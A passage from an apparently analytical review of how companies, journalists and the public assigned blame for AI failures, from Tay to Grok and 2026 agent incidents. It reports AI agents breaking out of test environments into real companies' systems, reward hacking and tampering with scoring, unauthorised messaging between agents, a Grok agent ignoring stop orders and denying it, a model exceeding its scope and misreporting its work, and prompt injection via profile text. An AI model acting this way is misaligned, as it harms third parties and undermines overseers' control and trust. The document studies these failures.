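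Some users surely competed to get the silliest compliment, but a question that compares Musk with Einstein can be answered with either name. If Grok reliably chose Musk, the users had found an existing bias, whether in the weights, the prompt or the posts it read. xAI could have tested this by asking the same questions with other people's names.

### December 2025 and January 2026: sexualised images

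From late December, users tagged Grok on X and asked it to sexualise photographs of real women and children, and Grok posted the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, and that around 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Almost 30 per cent of the identified images of children were still accessible in posts a week after they were found, according to *Два штата США подали в суд на SpaceX из-за сексуализированных дипфейков* (2026), a Russian news report.

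xAI did not blame an engineer or a stray instruction this time. By November 2026, when it was part of Musk's company SpaceX, its position was that the people responsible had deliberately broken the terms of use and tried to get around Grok's safeguards, according to Playtech.ro's *Companiile lui Elon Musk, date în judecată din cauza imaginilor sexuale*. It had even sued one user in July.

Blaming users is more reasonable here than in July 2025, since a person who asks for a naked picture of a stranger knows what they are asking for. But it does not explain the scale of three million images in eleven days, or about 190 a minute. If people had to get around safeguards to make them, doing so must have been very easy. A user needed only to supply a photograph and one sentence, and Grok edited the image and published it.

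The first remedies were narrow. *Grok Is a Straight Shooter* (Anirban, 2026) reports that X limited image editing to paying subscribers and said it would block edits that put real people in swimwear or underwear where local law forbids them. A fee reduces the number of people who can misuse a feature but doesn't change what the feature will do for those who pay.

Nine reporters tested the restrictions for Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised pictures in large numbers, but the Grok chatbot still made some, even after the reporters warned it that the people shown had not consented or would be humiliated. xAI had evidently restricted image generation more tightly on the public account than in the chatbot. The company later said it had strengthened its protections and now blocked such requests. Reuters ran its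 test before that statement, so the results do not contradict it.

### Later episodes in 2026

After January, xAI explained less. In July 2026, Grok Build, its tool for programmers, was found to have uploaded users' files. The company promised to delete the files and published the tool's code, but Willison saw no official explanation of why the uploads had happened.

In August 2026, users exploited the biographies on X profiles to make Grok post obscene claims about Musk, according to IBTimes UK (2026). This looks like a prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions in text that it should treat only as information. Willison wrote in December 2024 that a security researcher, Johann Rehberger, had reported several such attacks on Grok to xAI, which closed all the reports as merely "Informational". The users deserve some blame, but so does xAI, which had reports of similar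 weaknesses twenty months earlier.

Later that month, some users received long stretches of nonsense from Grok. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026) says xAI did not answer a request for comment. The Grok account on X did reply, calling the gibberish a rare and temporary glitch and advising people to start a new chat. The model may well have written that reply, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

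In November a researcher complained that an agent called Grok Bot, which can work in a user's other applications, had run automatic checks there without consent, ignored orders to stop and denied having done so. Elbadil's *رئيس تحرير* (2026) reports that the agent did ask permission before changing any data. Eight days after a customer contacted support, a switch to turn off the checks appeared in the settings, but they were on by default. The company did not reply to questions and gave users no explanation.

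### Did xAI spare the model and its managers?

Critics could reasonably conclude from these episodes that xAI blames anything except its model and its managers. The record supports the claim about managers more strongly than the claim about the model.

In its two most formal statements, in May and on 12 July 2025, xAI placed the fault outside the model. But on 8 July it had written about improving the training, and on 15 July it described a failure in how Grok 4 reasoned. Musk criticised the model openly. xAI usually fixed the prompt rather than the training process, even when it had described a problem that a prompt could only cover up. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it draws on had probably each played a part in July.

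xAI mostly presented its managers as uninvolved. It blamed an employee in February, an unnamed person in May and old code in July, and never said that an executive had made a bad decision. Yet Musk took a close and public interest in how Grok answered. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* describes his open frustration with Grok's political correctness. The day after the Hitler posts, Musk apologised to a user for a Grok reply that had listed Trump and misinformation as possible threats to Western civilisation, and promised to fix it in the morning. This suggests that staff knew what kind of change he wanted and had reason to make it quickly, though it does not prove that he ordered any of the changes that went wrong.

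The best evidence in xAI's favour is that it published the prompts. This let journalists see the "politically incorrect" line before the scandal broke, and let Willison check the repairs to Grok 4. In July xAI also quoted the embarrassing instructions it blamed, which a company interested only in protecting itself could have kept secret.

The system failed because xAI updated the public copy by hand, so a prompt could go live without appearing there, as the old one did on 7 July. Willison suggested publishing prompts automatically, so that each new one would appear as soon as Grok began to use it.

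Published prompts also can't show who asked for a change or who objected to it. In December 2026, New Mexico alleged in a lawsuit over the sexualised images that the company had ignored warnings from its own staff (Vikram, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*). If the state can prove that, blaming users who broke the rules will look much less adequate.

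## How developers explained models they withheld or paused in 2026

Much of the misconduct that developers disclosed in 2026 came from models working as agents, which carry out tasks by running programs, searching the web and using other tools. It mostly happened in tests, where users couldn't see it. OpenAI blamed its models and its controls for a break-in at another company. Anthropic first blamed a badly configured test and later blamed its models as well, while Meta named the contractor it had used for testing. In September, OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behavior in safety tests.

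### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July and assigned no blame in the heading, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation".

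OpenAI published a much fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. This time the company found fault with the models' behaviour, its safeguards and how its staff had handled early warnings.

OpenAI listed four kinds of bad behaviour by the models: cheating on tasks, continuing when a task seemed impossible, communicating with one another without permission and taking on each other's goals. The cheating is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to its own training. Cheating had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and the scoring had sometimes rewarded it. The test itself made the behaviour worse, because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks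 that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board.

Some agents refused to take part, and one called what the others were doing "clearly unethical". The agents all ran on one of two models, so the same weights probably produced both refusals and break-ins. This makes it hard to call either model simply malicious.

OpenAI also admitted that it had run the test without the safeguards its customers get. In a later experiment, it found that ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold. It also had software that reads a model's working notes for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These findings are good evidence that the missing safeguards mattered, but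 they don't show that the models themselves were sound.

The most damaging part of the account is that people at OpenAI had noticed something wrong and the work had gone ahead, as with GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. In a technical report published the same day, OpenAI wrote that an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI halted such tests in early July, after agents had taken over part of its own research system. It resumed them on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began within days.

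OpenAI wrote in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, it replaced "should" with "could" in the same sentence, conceding only that an earlier response was possible. OpenAI had a legal reason to choose its words carefully, since a group of Republican state attorneys general had already asked it to preserve documents about the breach, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the technical report more bluntly, saying that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

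OpenAI also called the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events, but its own evidence makes the combination look less rare. Cheating and serious unauthorised communication had both increased during training, and the test's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible.

Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers most of what the agents did to Hugging Face but not the weeks in which staff missed the warnings, so outsiders have checked OpenAI's account of its models' behaviour more closely than its account of its own conduct.

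OpenAI's remedies addressed all three kinds of fault. It locked away the research model's weights, stopped training models derived from it, extended its monitoring and promised clearer rules about who can stop a test. It also told staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

In a smaller incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot, although the company had meant it to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI was detecting such behaviour much faster than in May but was still slow to stop it, unless it had classed this alert as less severe. OpenAI then paused training and other work with tools for its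 most capable models.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them with access.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools, while an alignment failure lies in the model itself. Anthropic reasoned that the models had followed the test's instructions while mistaken about where they were.

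The excuse that a model believed it was in an exercise holds only until the model realises its target is real. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on but convinced itself otherwise. The newest, a research model, stopped once it had concluded that the target was real. Anthropic found this pattern somewhat reassuring, but warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

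Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture". In a blameless postmortem, engineers look for the causes of a failure without singling anyone out for punishment. By writing "as if", Anthropic promised repairs without accepting sole responsibility. But it did name its own omissions, including failing to check the internet connection before the tests and failing to read enough of the logs afterwards.

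A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) called the incidents "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic did not say what had changed its mind. One likely influence is an incident that the British government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain what happened.

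Anthropic suspected that flawed training had contributed. Some of its training tasks were impossible to complete honestly or easy to cheat on, and by the spring it was producing tasks faster than it could check them. Human reviewers also wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automated checks. To test the idea, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring, while the models Anthropic had released did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that bad training tasks can produce this kind of misconduct, but it is weaker evidence about the real incidents, which involved models that Anthropic had trained more carefully.

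The same post describes a rollback the public never saw. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking, changed the training tasks and resumed from the earlier state. Anthropic could return to a point before the model had learned reward hacking because it caught the problem during training, whereas OpenAI caught its problem with GPT-4o after release.

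Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth break-in, from January, that the first search had missed. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic now called the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than the others because the model had tried eight times to abandon the task and had no way to do so. Anthropic added that many of these behaviours had "changed considerably" in later generations, though in July it had cautioned against reading too much into such a pattern.

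Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate, with access to the company's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. As written, those terms are much broader than the ones OpenAI had set.

### Meta and its testing contractor

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an Israeli company that measures how well AI models can hack. In early August, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that one of their models had also broken into an outside organisation's systems during an Irregular test. In *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Griffin and Metz identify Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1, which the company had recently released.

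The underlying problem was apparently the same in all three companies' tests, so their descriptions are easy to compare:

| Company | How it described the cause | Whose mistake this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" | Both companies' |
| OpenAI, 4 August | A "misconfiguration" in a testing environment | Nobody's in particular |
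| Meta, 5 August | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" | Irregular's |
| Irregular, 5 August | The "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed | Nobody's in particular |

In its reply, Irregular neither accepted nor disputed Meta's accusation. It told reporters that the model had not escaped from a closed environment or done anything sophisticated, that there were "no current open issues", and that Irregular was writing a paper on how to run such tests safely.

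Meta had some reason to blame its contractor, Irregular. Models from three developers had gone wrong in Irregular's tests, which suggests that the tests may have been at fault. According to Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, OpenAI's model had attacked a real website that had the same name as the test's fictional target. One of Anthropic's incidents began with the same kind of coincidence, and Anthropic says that Irregular had chosen the name.

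But Meta had hired Irregular and supplied the model. Meta learned of the break-in only when Irregular told it, which suggests that Meta was not watching the test closely. Anthropic had just admitted to this kind of neglect, but Meta did not mention it. Meta said that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability" but did not say whether a well-behaved model should have done so. It promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

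### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle complicated work with little supervision, in October 2026. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also criticised how the model reported its work to users. In some tests it had gone beyond its task without asking, or had given an inaccurate account of its actions. It was not the model involved in the incident of 20 September.

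This is unusually direct criticism by a company of its own model. Jain did not mention users, a contractor or a stray instruction. Even so, the fault stems from a choice OpenAI made. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI had described the same tension in August in its account of Hugging Face, and had written that it was already adding new training against such behaviour to its next generation of models. Either that training came too late for GPT-6.1 Astra or it had not worked well enough.

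Press reports said that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more "deceptive" than its predecessor. The word suggests an intention to mislead, but a model that wrongly reports finishing a job may just be mistaken. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and that the original report did not say which. OpenAI could have made the charge clearer by publishing the results.

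### Withholding a model and withdrawing one

If a company withdraws a chatbot after public harm and says the model was faulty, people will ask why it released the model. xAI avoided that question in July 2025 by insisting that Grok's antisemitic posts had nothing to do with the underlying model. A company that withholds a model can call it faulty and take credit for finding the fault before release. Jain's criticism accompanied a product delay, but OpenAI did not have to admit to a bad release.

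OpenAI may also have better grounds for blaming the model. After a public failure, it is hard to tell how much the model, the users and the system prompt each contributed. In a test, a developer can give the old and new models the same tasks and instructions, so any consistent difference in behaviour comes from the models. If OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor in this way, it had stronger evidence that the model was at fault than xAI ever offered that Grok was not.

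Outsiders, though, find a withheld model harder to judge. Anyone could read the flattering replies that GPT-4o's users had posted and disagree with OpenAI, but all the public has on GPT-6.1 Astra is a few sentences from its developer.

The break-ins during tests fall between the two situations, because models running without their usual safeguards harmed real organisations. OpenAI could be frank about a research model that had no customers, and it repeatedly pointed out that its products had protections the test lacked. Meta, which had a model on the market, blamed its contractor. But commercial interest does not explain everything, since Anthropic criticised Mythos 5's reasoning while some of the company's partners were using the model.

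A withheld model can still affect later ones through distillation, the common practice of training a new model on an existing one's answers. The new model can pick up bad habits this way, as OpenAI's models probably did with goblins. In its technical report on Hugging Face, OpenAI promised to run alignment tests on unreleased models that it uses as "teachers for distillation". It also stopped work on models derived from the research model behind the break-in.

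Jain said OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what users should get, which doesn't rule out using the model to train a successor. That would make sense commercially, because Astra finished difficult tasks better than its predecessor. But the records of those tasks could also contain the unauthorised steps and inaccurate reports that kept it from release, and OpenAI would have to find and remove them before training another model on the records.

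## Studies of whom the press and users blamed

In a study of 56 news stories about Tay, journalists blamed Twitter users more than twice as often as they blamed Microsoft. In a separate study of tweets, some people pitied Tay and others feared it. Almost ten years later, critics complained that news outlets were reporting apologies from Grok that nobody at xAI had written.

Studies like these measure opinions about what caused a failure, and those opinions may be wrong. Richards and colleagues note that critics of the AI Incident Database think news reports contain too little technical detail to teach engineers much. The researchers therefore use the reports as a record of how people reacted. Even a hundred stories blaming users would not prove that users caused a chatbot to fail, especially if the reporters had all read the same company statement.

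### How journalists explained Tay

For *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (2019), Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé collected 56 stories about Tay from 13 online outlets. They began with the most-read newspaper sites in Spain and added foreign titles such as *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and *Wired*.

Three coders sorted the stories by frame, the angle from which a journalist presents an event. They used five frames from earlier research on political news: conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and attribution of responsibility. The researchers also recorded who caused the trouble, how it happened and who suffered from it. In a story about trolls teaching an innocent chatbot to be racist, for example, users would be the responsible party and Tay would be the harmed one.

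About half of the stories used the responsibility frame, and none used economic consequences or morality. The main results on blame and harm were these:

| Question | Answer | Share of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible? | Twitter users | 40% |
| | Microsoft | 17% |
| What was the cause? | An organised attack by users | About a third |
| | Users and Tay's software interacting | 18% |
| | A failure of Tay's learning code | 14% |
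| Who was harmed? | Tay | 33% |
| | The groups Tay had insulted | 12% |
| | Microsoft | 5% |

Gunkel feared in 2016 that people were getting used to "the computer did it" as an explanation. These figures offer little support for that fear, since only 14 per cent of the stories blamed the failure on Tay's code. They fit better with his other complaint, that Microsoft had blamed the public, because many journalists also blamed the public.

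A third of the stories treated Tay as a person or a "baby robot" that bullies had hurt. Only 12 per cent treated women, black people, Jews or other groups as the injured party, although Tay had insulted them publicly on Twitter. The researchers found no story that explicitly discussed what hate speech does to people.

A quarter of the stories said Tay had become a mirror of the worst of humanity. This metaphor makes it easy to overlook Microsoft's choice to put Tay on Twitter.

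Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's version of events. They have direct evidence for part of this, since journalists in 21 per cent of the stories repeated remarks from a company conference speech by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, such as his wish for technology that gets the best of humanity. They also point out that Peter Lee had called the incident a "coordinated attack", which is how a third of the stories explained it.

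The second piece of evidence is weaker, because reporters could have concluded without Lee's help that users had attacked Tay. Anyone could watch users goading it, and one technology writer found people on the message boards 4chan and 8chan sharing a trick for making it repeat racist statements.

The researchers themselves think that everyone who interacted with Tay shares some responsibility for what it did, but that only Microsoft must account for it, both by answering for what happened and by preventing a repetition. Press coverage that mostly blamed users looks biased by that standard, but would seem fairly reasonable to someone who thought the trolls deserved most of the blame.

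### How far the figures can be trusted

The coders agreed well when sorting the material into frames, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce). The researchers give no separate score for who was responsible or who was harmed, which are the results that matter most for blame.

The sample also leans towards Spain. The researchers list 13 outlets, seven publishing in Spanish and six in English, but state the totals the other way round. They don't say how many stories came from each language, so readers can't tell whether Spanish-speaking and English-speaking journalists blamed different people.

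The dates are another difficulty. The researchers say the stories appeared between April and November 2016, but Microsoft released Tay, withdrew it, apologised and accidentally switched it on again in March. If the dates are right, the sample leaves out all the first reports, which probably had the most readers. But the dates may be a mistake, since a third of the stories gave the shutdown and Microsoft's apology as the main consequence, which sounds like news from March. The sample is also small, and Microsoft's 17 per cent amounts to nine or ten of the 56 stories.

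An earlier and much less formal sample covers the missing week. *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016), published on 27 March 2016 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI, includes what Scherer called a small sampling of headlines. He thought the media had "overwhelmingly focused" on the people who talked to Tay rather than the people who designed it. He chose the headlines himself and didn't do a count, so the post gives no percentage, but it does suggest that the early coverage had the same emphasis.

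Scherer also noticed that although those headlines blamed the trolls, most of the stories under them stated or implied that Microsoft should have foreseen the trouble. *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, for example, wrote that the company had lacked the foresight to stop Tay from learning inappropriate replies.

The gap between 40 and 17 per cent is harder to interpret because Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues don't say whether a story could count against more than one party. In a hypothetical set of ten stories, six mainly blame users, two mainly blame the company and two blame nobody, but four of the six that blame users add that the company should have been better prepared. If coders recorded only the main culprit, users would be blamed in 60 per cent of the stories and the company in 20 per cent, but if they recorded everyone the journalist criticised, each would be blamed in 60 per cent.

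Scherer had some sympathy for Microsoft, since politeness varies between cultures and a bot that is barred from learning bad things may miss good ones too. Still, he doubted that blaming users would work as a general rule. Tay sent nearly 100,000 tweets in less than a day, and a bad habit might come from thousands of small things said by many different people, some of whom might not know that a machine was learning from them. These doubts apply to the abuse that Tay generated itself, but not to the slurs that people had it repeat by typing "repeat after me", because everyone could see where those words had come from.

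### What Twitter users wrote about Tay

In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) studied what people on Twitter said about the chatbot Tay. They collected 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016 with hashtags such as #taytweets. They first read the tweets for recurring themes and grouped them by wording and tone, then compared their separate impressions to catch anything one of them might have missed or misread.

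They found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a naive, vulnerable victim and blamed Twitter, millennials or humanity in general for corrupting it. One person adapted the proverb that it takes a village to raise a child, adding that if the village is Twitter, the child turns out a "vulgar, racist, junkie troll". Others saw Tay as a threat, mentioning the *Terminator* films and worrying about machines that nobody could control. New America, an American think tank, describes much the same split in *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, with some people calling Tay a mirror of society and others an omen of dystopia.

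The victim theme closely resembles the news stories about a baby robot and its bullies. The threat theme is closer to what Gunkel meant, because people who fear a runaway machine see the machine itself as acting. So he was right that some people thought this way, but Neff and Nagy's study can't show how many did.

Neff and Nagy used a method designed to find out how people understand an experience. They didn't count the tweets in each theme, so either view could have been far more common than the other. A count would also have covered only people who used a Tay hashtag, and most people who read about Tay probably never tweeted about it.

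Microsoft plays little part in either theme. One user asked why the company should apologise when Tay had only held up a mirror. Another accused it of creating "the new Ultron", after the murderous robot in the Marvel comics. Neff and Nagy selected tweets that referred to Tay's actions and personality, so they may have missed people who wrote only that Microsoft had been careless. The scarcity of comments about Microsoft therefore doesn't show that Twitter users excused the company.

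Some people blamed Microsoft directly. Zoe Quinn, a game designer whom Tay had insulted, tweeted that designers who don't ask how their work could hurt someone have failed. Another critic, Sinders, wrote that if a bot can learn racism, "that's a design flaw". Neff and Nagy quote both in their history of the episode rather than under the two themes.

Neff and Nagy find neither theme a satisfying explanation. They propose "symbiotic agency", the idea that a chatbot's behaviour comes from people and software acting on each other. Their best evidence is the contrast between Tay and XiaoIce, its better-behaved Chinese counterpart. Their account of the cause is sensible and resembles the explanation in 18 per cent of the news stories, but it does not settle who was at fault.

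### How companies' replies and press coverage interact

In *"Rogue machines" and crisis communication*, Prahl and Goh (2021) compared what the company said after each of 23 AI failures with the press coverage that followed, to see which responses helped. Several standard strategies from crisis research could be effective, while others tended to fail.

Researchers can't easily tell from coverage alone whether a company's reply worked. A company whose AI has done something dreadful will get bad press almost whatever it says, and it will probably word its reply differently from a company with a minor embarrassment. With 23 cases, researchers can't do much to separate the effect of the reply from the effect of the failure.

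In a 2022 study of European news, Barassi and colleagues found that reporters explained AI errors in many different ways and assigned responsibility inconsistently (cited in Jimenez Barreto and colleagues).

Jimenez Barreto and colleagues showed 58 American consumers a newspaper report about a company's faulty chatbot. The report included arguments for blaming the company, its customers, the chatbot and the developer. The participants reached no consensus about which of the four was responsible.

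In a second study, the same researchers tested whether the reputation of a company that blames its customers depends on whom the press blamed. They gave 586 Americans a news story about an invented airline whose chatbot had failed. Depending on the version, the story blamed the airline, the chatbot, the developer or the customers. Everyone then read a reply in which the airline blamed its customers, with or without expressing sympathy for them. Participants rated the airline's reputation from 1 to 7.

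| The airline's reply | News story blamed customers | News story blamed someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed customers, no sympathy | 3.96 | 3.46 |
| Blamed customers, with sympathy | 4.28 | 4.29 |

Blaming the customers hurt the airline less if the press had already blamed them, but whom the press had blamed made no difference when the airline also expressed sympathy. Microsoft may have benefited similarly in 2016, when it described an attack to readers who had already seen similar accounts in the news. But a half-point difference on a rating scale for an invented airline is weak evidence about a real company. Nobody in the study read an apology or an admission of fault, so the results don't show that blaming customers works better than accepting blame.

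### When "Grok apologised"

In July 2025 the radio station KOST 103.5 published a story headlined "Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts". xAI had written the apology and posted it on Grok's account on X, so the headline attributed a real company statement to the chatbot.

On 1 January 2026 the Grok account posted an apology about a sexualised image of two young girls, which began "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025". The post called the image "a failure in safeguards" and said that xAI was reviewing the matter. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) reported that Grok had generated the post because a user asked for it, and that xAI had said nothing for days.

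Many outlets reported the message as an apology from Grok. Newsweek's headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls", according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, a newsletter article criticising the coverage. Reuters used "Grok says", and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. Reporters who contacted xAI got an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Readers who saw only the headlines could easily have believed that xAI had admitted responsibility.

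Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) argued that Grok cannot apologise, because it isn't human and has no sense of what is happening. User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability* made the same point and listed many more outlets that had quoted Grok as apologising.

Coverage of ChatGPT had drawn the same complaint before coverage of Grok did. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* objected to a *Wall Street Journal* alert telling subscribers that ChatGPT had "admitted to fueling a man's delusions" in "a stunning moment of self reflection". The article accused headline writers of blaming the bot instead of the company that built it.

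### Why a generated apology says nothing about the company

*No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* reports that Grok wrote its remorseful message for a user who had asked for "a heartfelt apology note", and wrote a defiant non-apology for another user who had asked for one. Because a chatbot writes text that fits the request, neither reply shows whether xAI was sorry.

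The factual claims in such a message also need checking. A model can repeat details from the user's request or the surrounding thread, some of which may be right, but it has no information about what a company's staff are doing unless someone has provided it. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* explains that a model can't even look up what was in its own training data. When Grok wrote that xAI was reviewing the matter, it may only have been reproducing what apologies usually contain.

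Grok is an awkward case because xAI's own statements and the model's replies can appear under the same name. One clue to who wrote a post is whether it contains information that only the company could have known. xAI's July 2025 statement quoted instructions that outsiders had never seen. The January 2026 message answered a stranger's request and contained no such information.

Some posts are harder to classify. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes one that read "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", and attributes it to Grok. The word "we" suggests that staff wrote it, but a model can also write "we". Neither X nor xAI had confirmed the fixes when some outlets reported that they were on the way. A careful reporter would have treated the post as an unverified claim and asked the company to confirm it.

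In January, xAI got headlines about an apology without having to admit anything, and it could disown the wording at any time. The company need not have planned this, since a user requested the apology and journalists reported it.

### The case for ordinary shorthand

These headlines can also be defended. People constantly talk about machines as if they were people, and this rarely misleads anyone. Bryson, who argued in 2016 that bots should never carry moral responsibility, told Tech Policy Press that it is "normal to use human anthropomorphic metaphors" about anything, including cars and ships. Headline writers also have little space, and "Grok" is the name readers know.

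Much of the coverage is easy to defend because it identifies the chatbot only as a cause. The headline *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) has the chatbot as its subject, but claims only that Grok produced the images, which it did. Verbs such as "apologises" and "admits" go further, because they imply that somebody has accepted responsibility.

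News outlets use "apologises" as shorthand in other stories. When a newspaper reports that Downing Street has apologised, readers correctly assume that the prime minister's office issued a statement. A reader who treats "Grok apologises" the same way will wrongly assume that xAI issued one. So the shorthand can mislead even people who know that chatbots have no feelings. Techdirt's point that Grok isn't human doesn't quite address this problem.

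The *Los Angeles Times* ran a report by Christopher under the headline *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children*. Including the company's name tells readers whose bot it is, but the headline still attributes the apology to the bot, and the name makes that apology sound more official.

Some of the articles were better than their headlines. NewsNation's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls*, a report from The Hill, mentions in its second paragraph that a user had asked for the apology. An Ars Technica article on User Mag's list put "apology" in quotation marks and led its headline with xAI's silence, but it also said Grok had "admitted" to generating the images, so either side could cite it as an example.

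IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* reports that some users replied to Grok's apology by saying that an AI can't feel regret and that its developers were to blame. One said that apologising is easy for code that "can't meaningfully face consequences". But people who reply to a post have usually read it with some care, and they may not be typical of those who only see a headline.

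### Why the Tay and Grok coverage can't be compared

The evidence doesn't show that the press moved from blaming users in 2016 to blaming the machine by 2026, because the articles and headlines from the two years were selected differently. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues chose their stories by a rule and coded what journalists had written about responsibility. The critics of the Grok coverage picked headlines as examples of bad practice and had no reason to collect good ones. A critic could also have found headlines from 2016 that treated Tay as a person, and articles from 2026 that blamed users for asking Grok for the pictures.

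The chatbots' misconduct also differed. Tay's attackers mostly wanted to make it look bad, whereas people who used Grok to undress strangers in photos were harming someone directly. If journalists blamed users more in one case than in the other, the reason may be what those users did.

The two counts of #keep4o posts can't fill the gap between Tay and Grok, because Lai and Wu studied users, not the press. A fair comparison would need stories about each chatbot from the same outlets, published the same number of days after the misconduct. Coders would have to read each article in full and record separately whether the journalist blamed the users, the model and the company.

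## Experiments on whom people blame for an AI system's wrongdoing

Experiments avoid part of that difficulty because the researchers decide what everyone reads. In a vignette experiment, people judge a short written case, and the researchers change a detail between versions to see whether the blame changes. In most experiments on AI, people put some blame on the AI but more on the people or company behind it. The results conflict on whether blaming the AI reduces the blame on the company, partly because researchers have asked about blame in different ways.

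### Seven events from the news

Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, used seven events that the media had publicised. In one, an AI judging a beauty contest picked mostly light-skinned winners, and the press called it racist. The researchers varied whether the story ended in a moral violation and whether it included information about the algorithm that produced the result.

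Only 43.5 per cent of the people who read about a violation were sure that one had occurred, even though the events had made the news as scandals. This makes average blame scores harder to interpret, because a low score can come from someone who excuses the company or someone who thinks nothing wrong happened. Participants were more likely to report a violation when they had read about the algorithm.

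A violation raised participants' ratings of the AI's wrongness, but not of the organisation's, the programmer's or the users'. Participants could still have rated the organisation's wrongness higher than the AI's. This would happen if, for example, the AI's rating rose from 1 for a fair contest to 3 for a biased one, while the organisation's was 4 for both.

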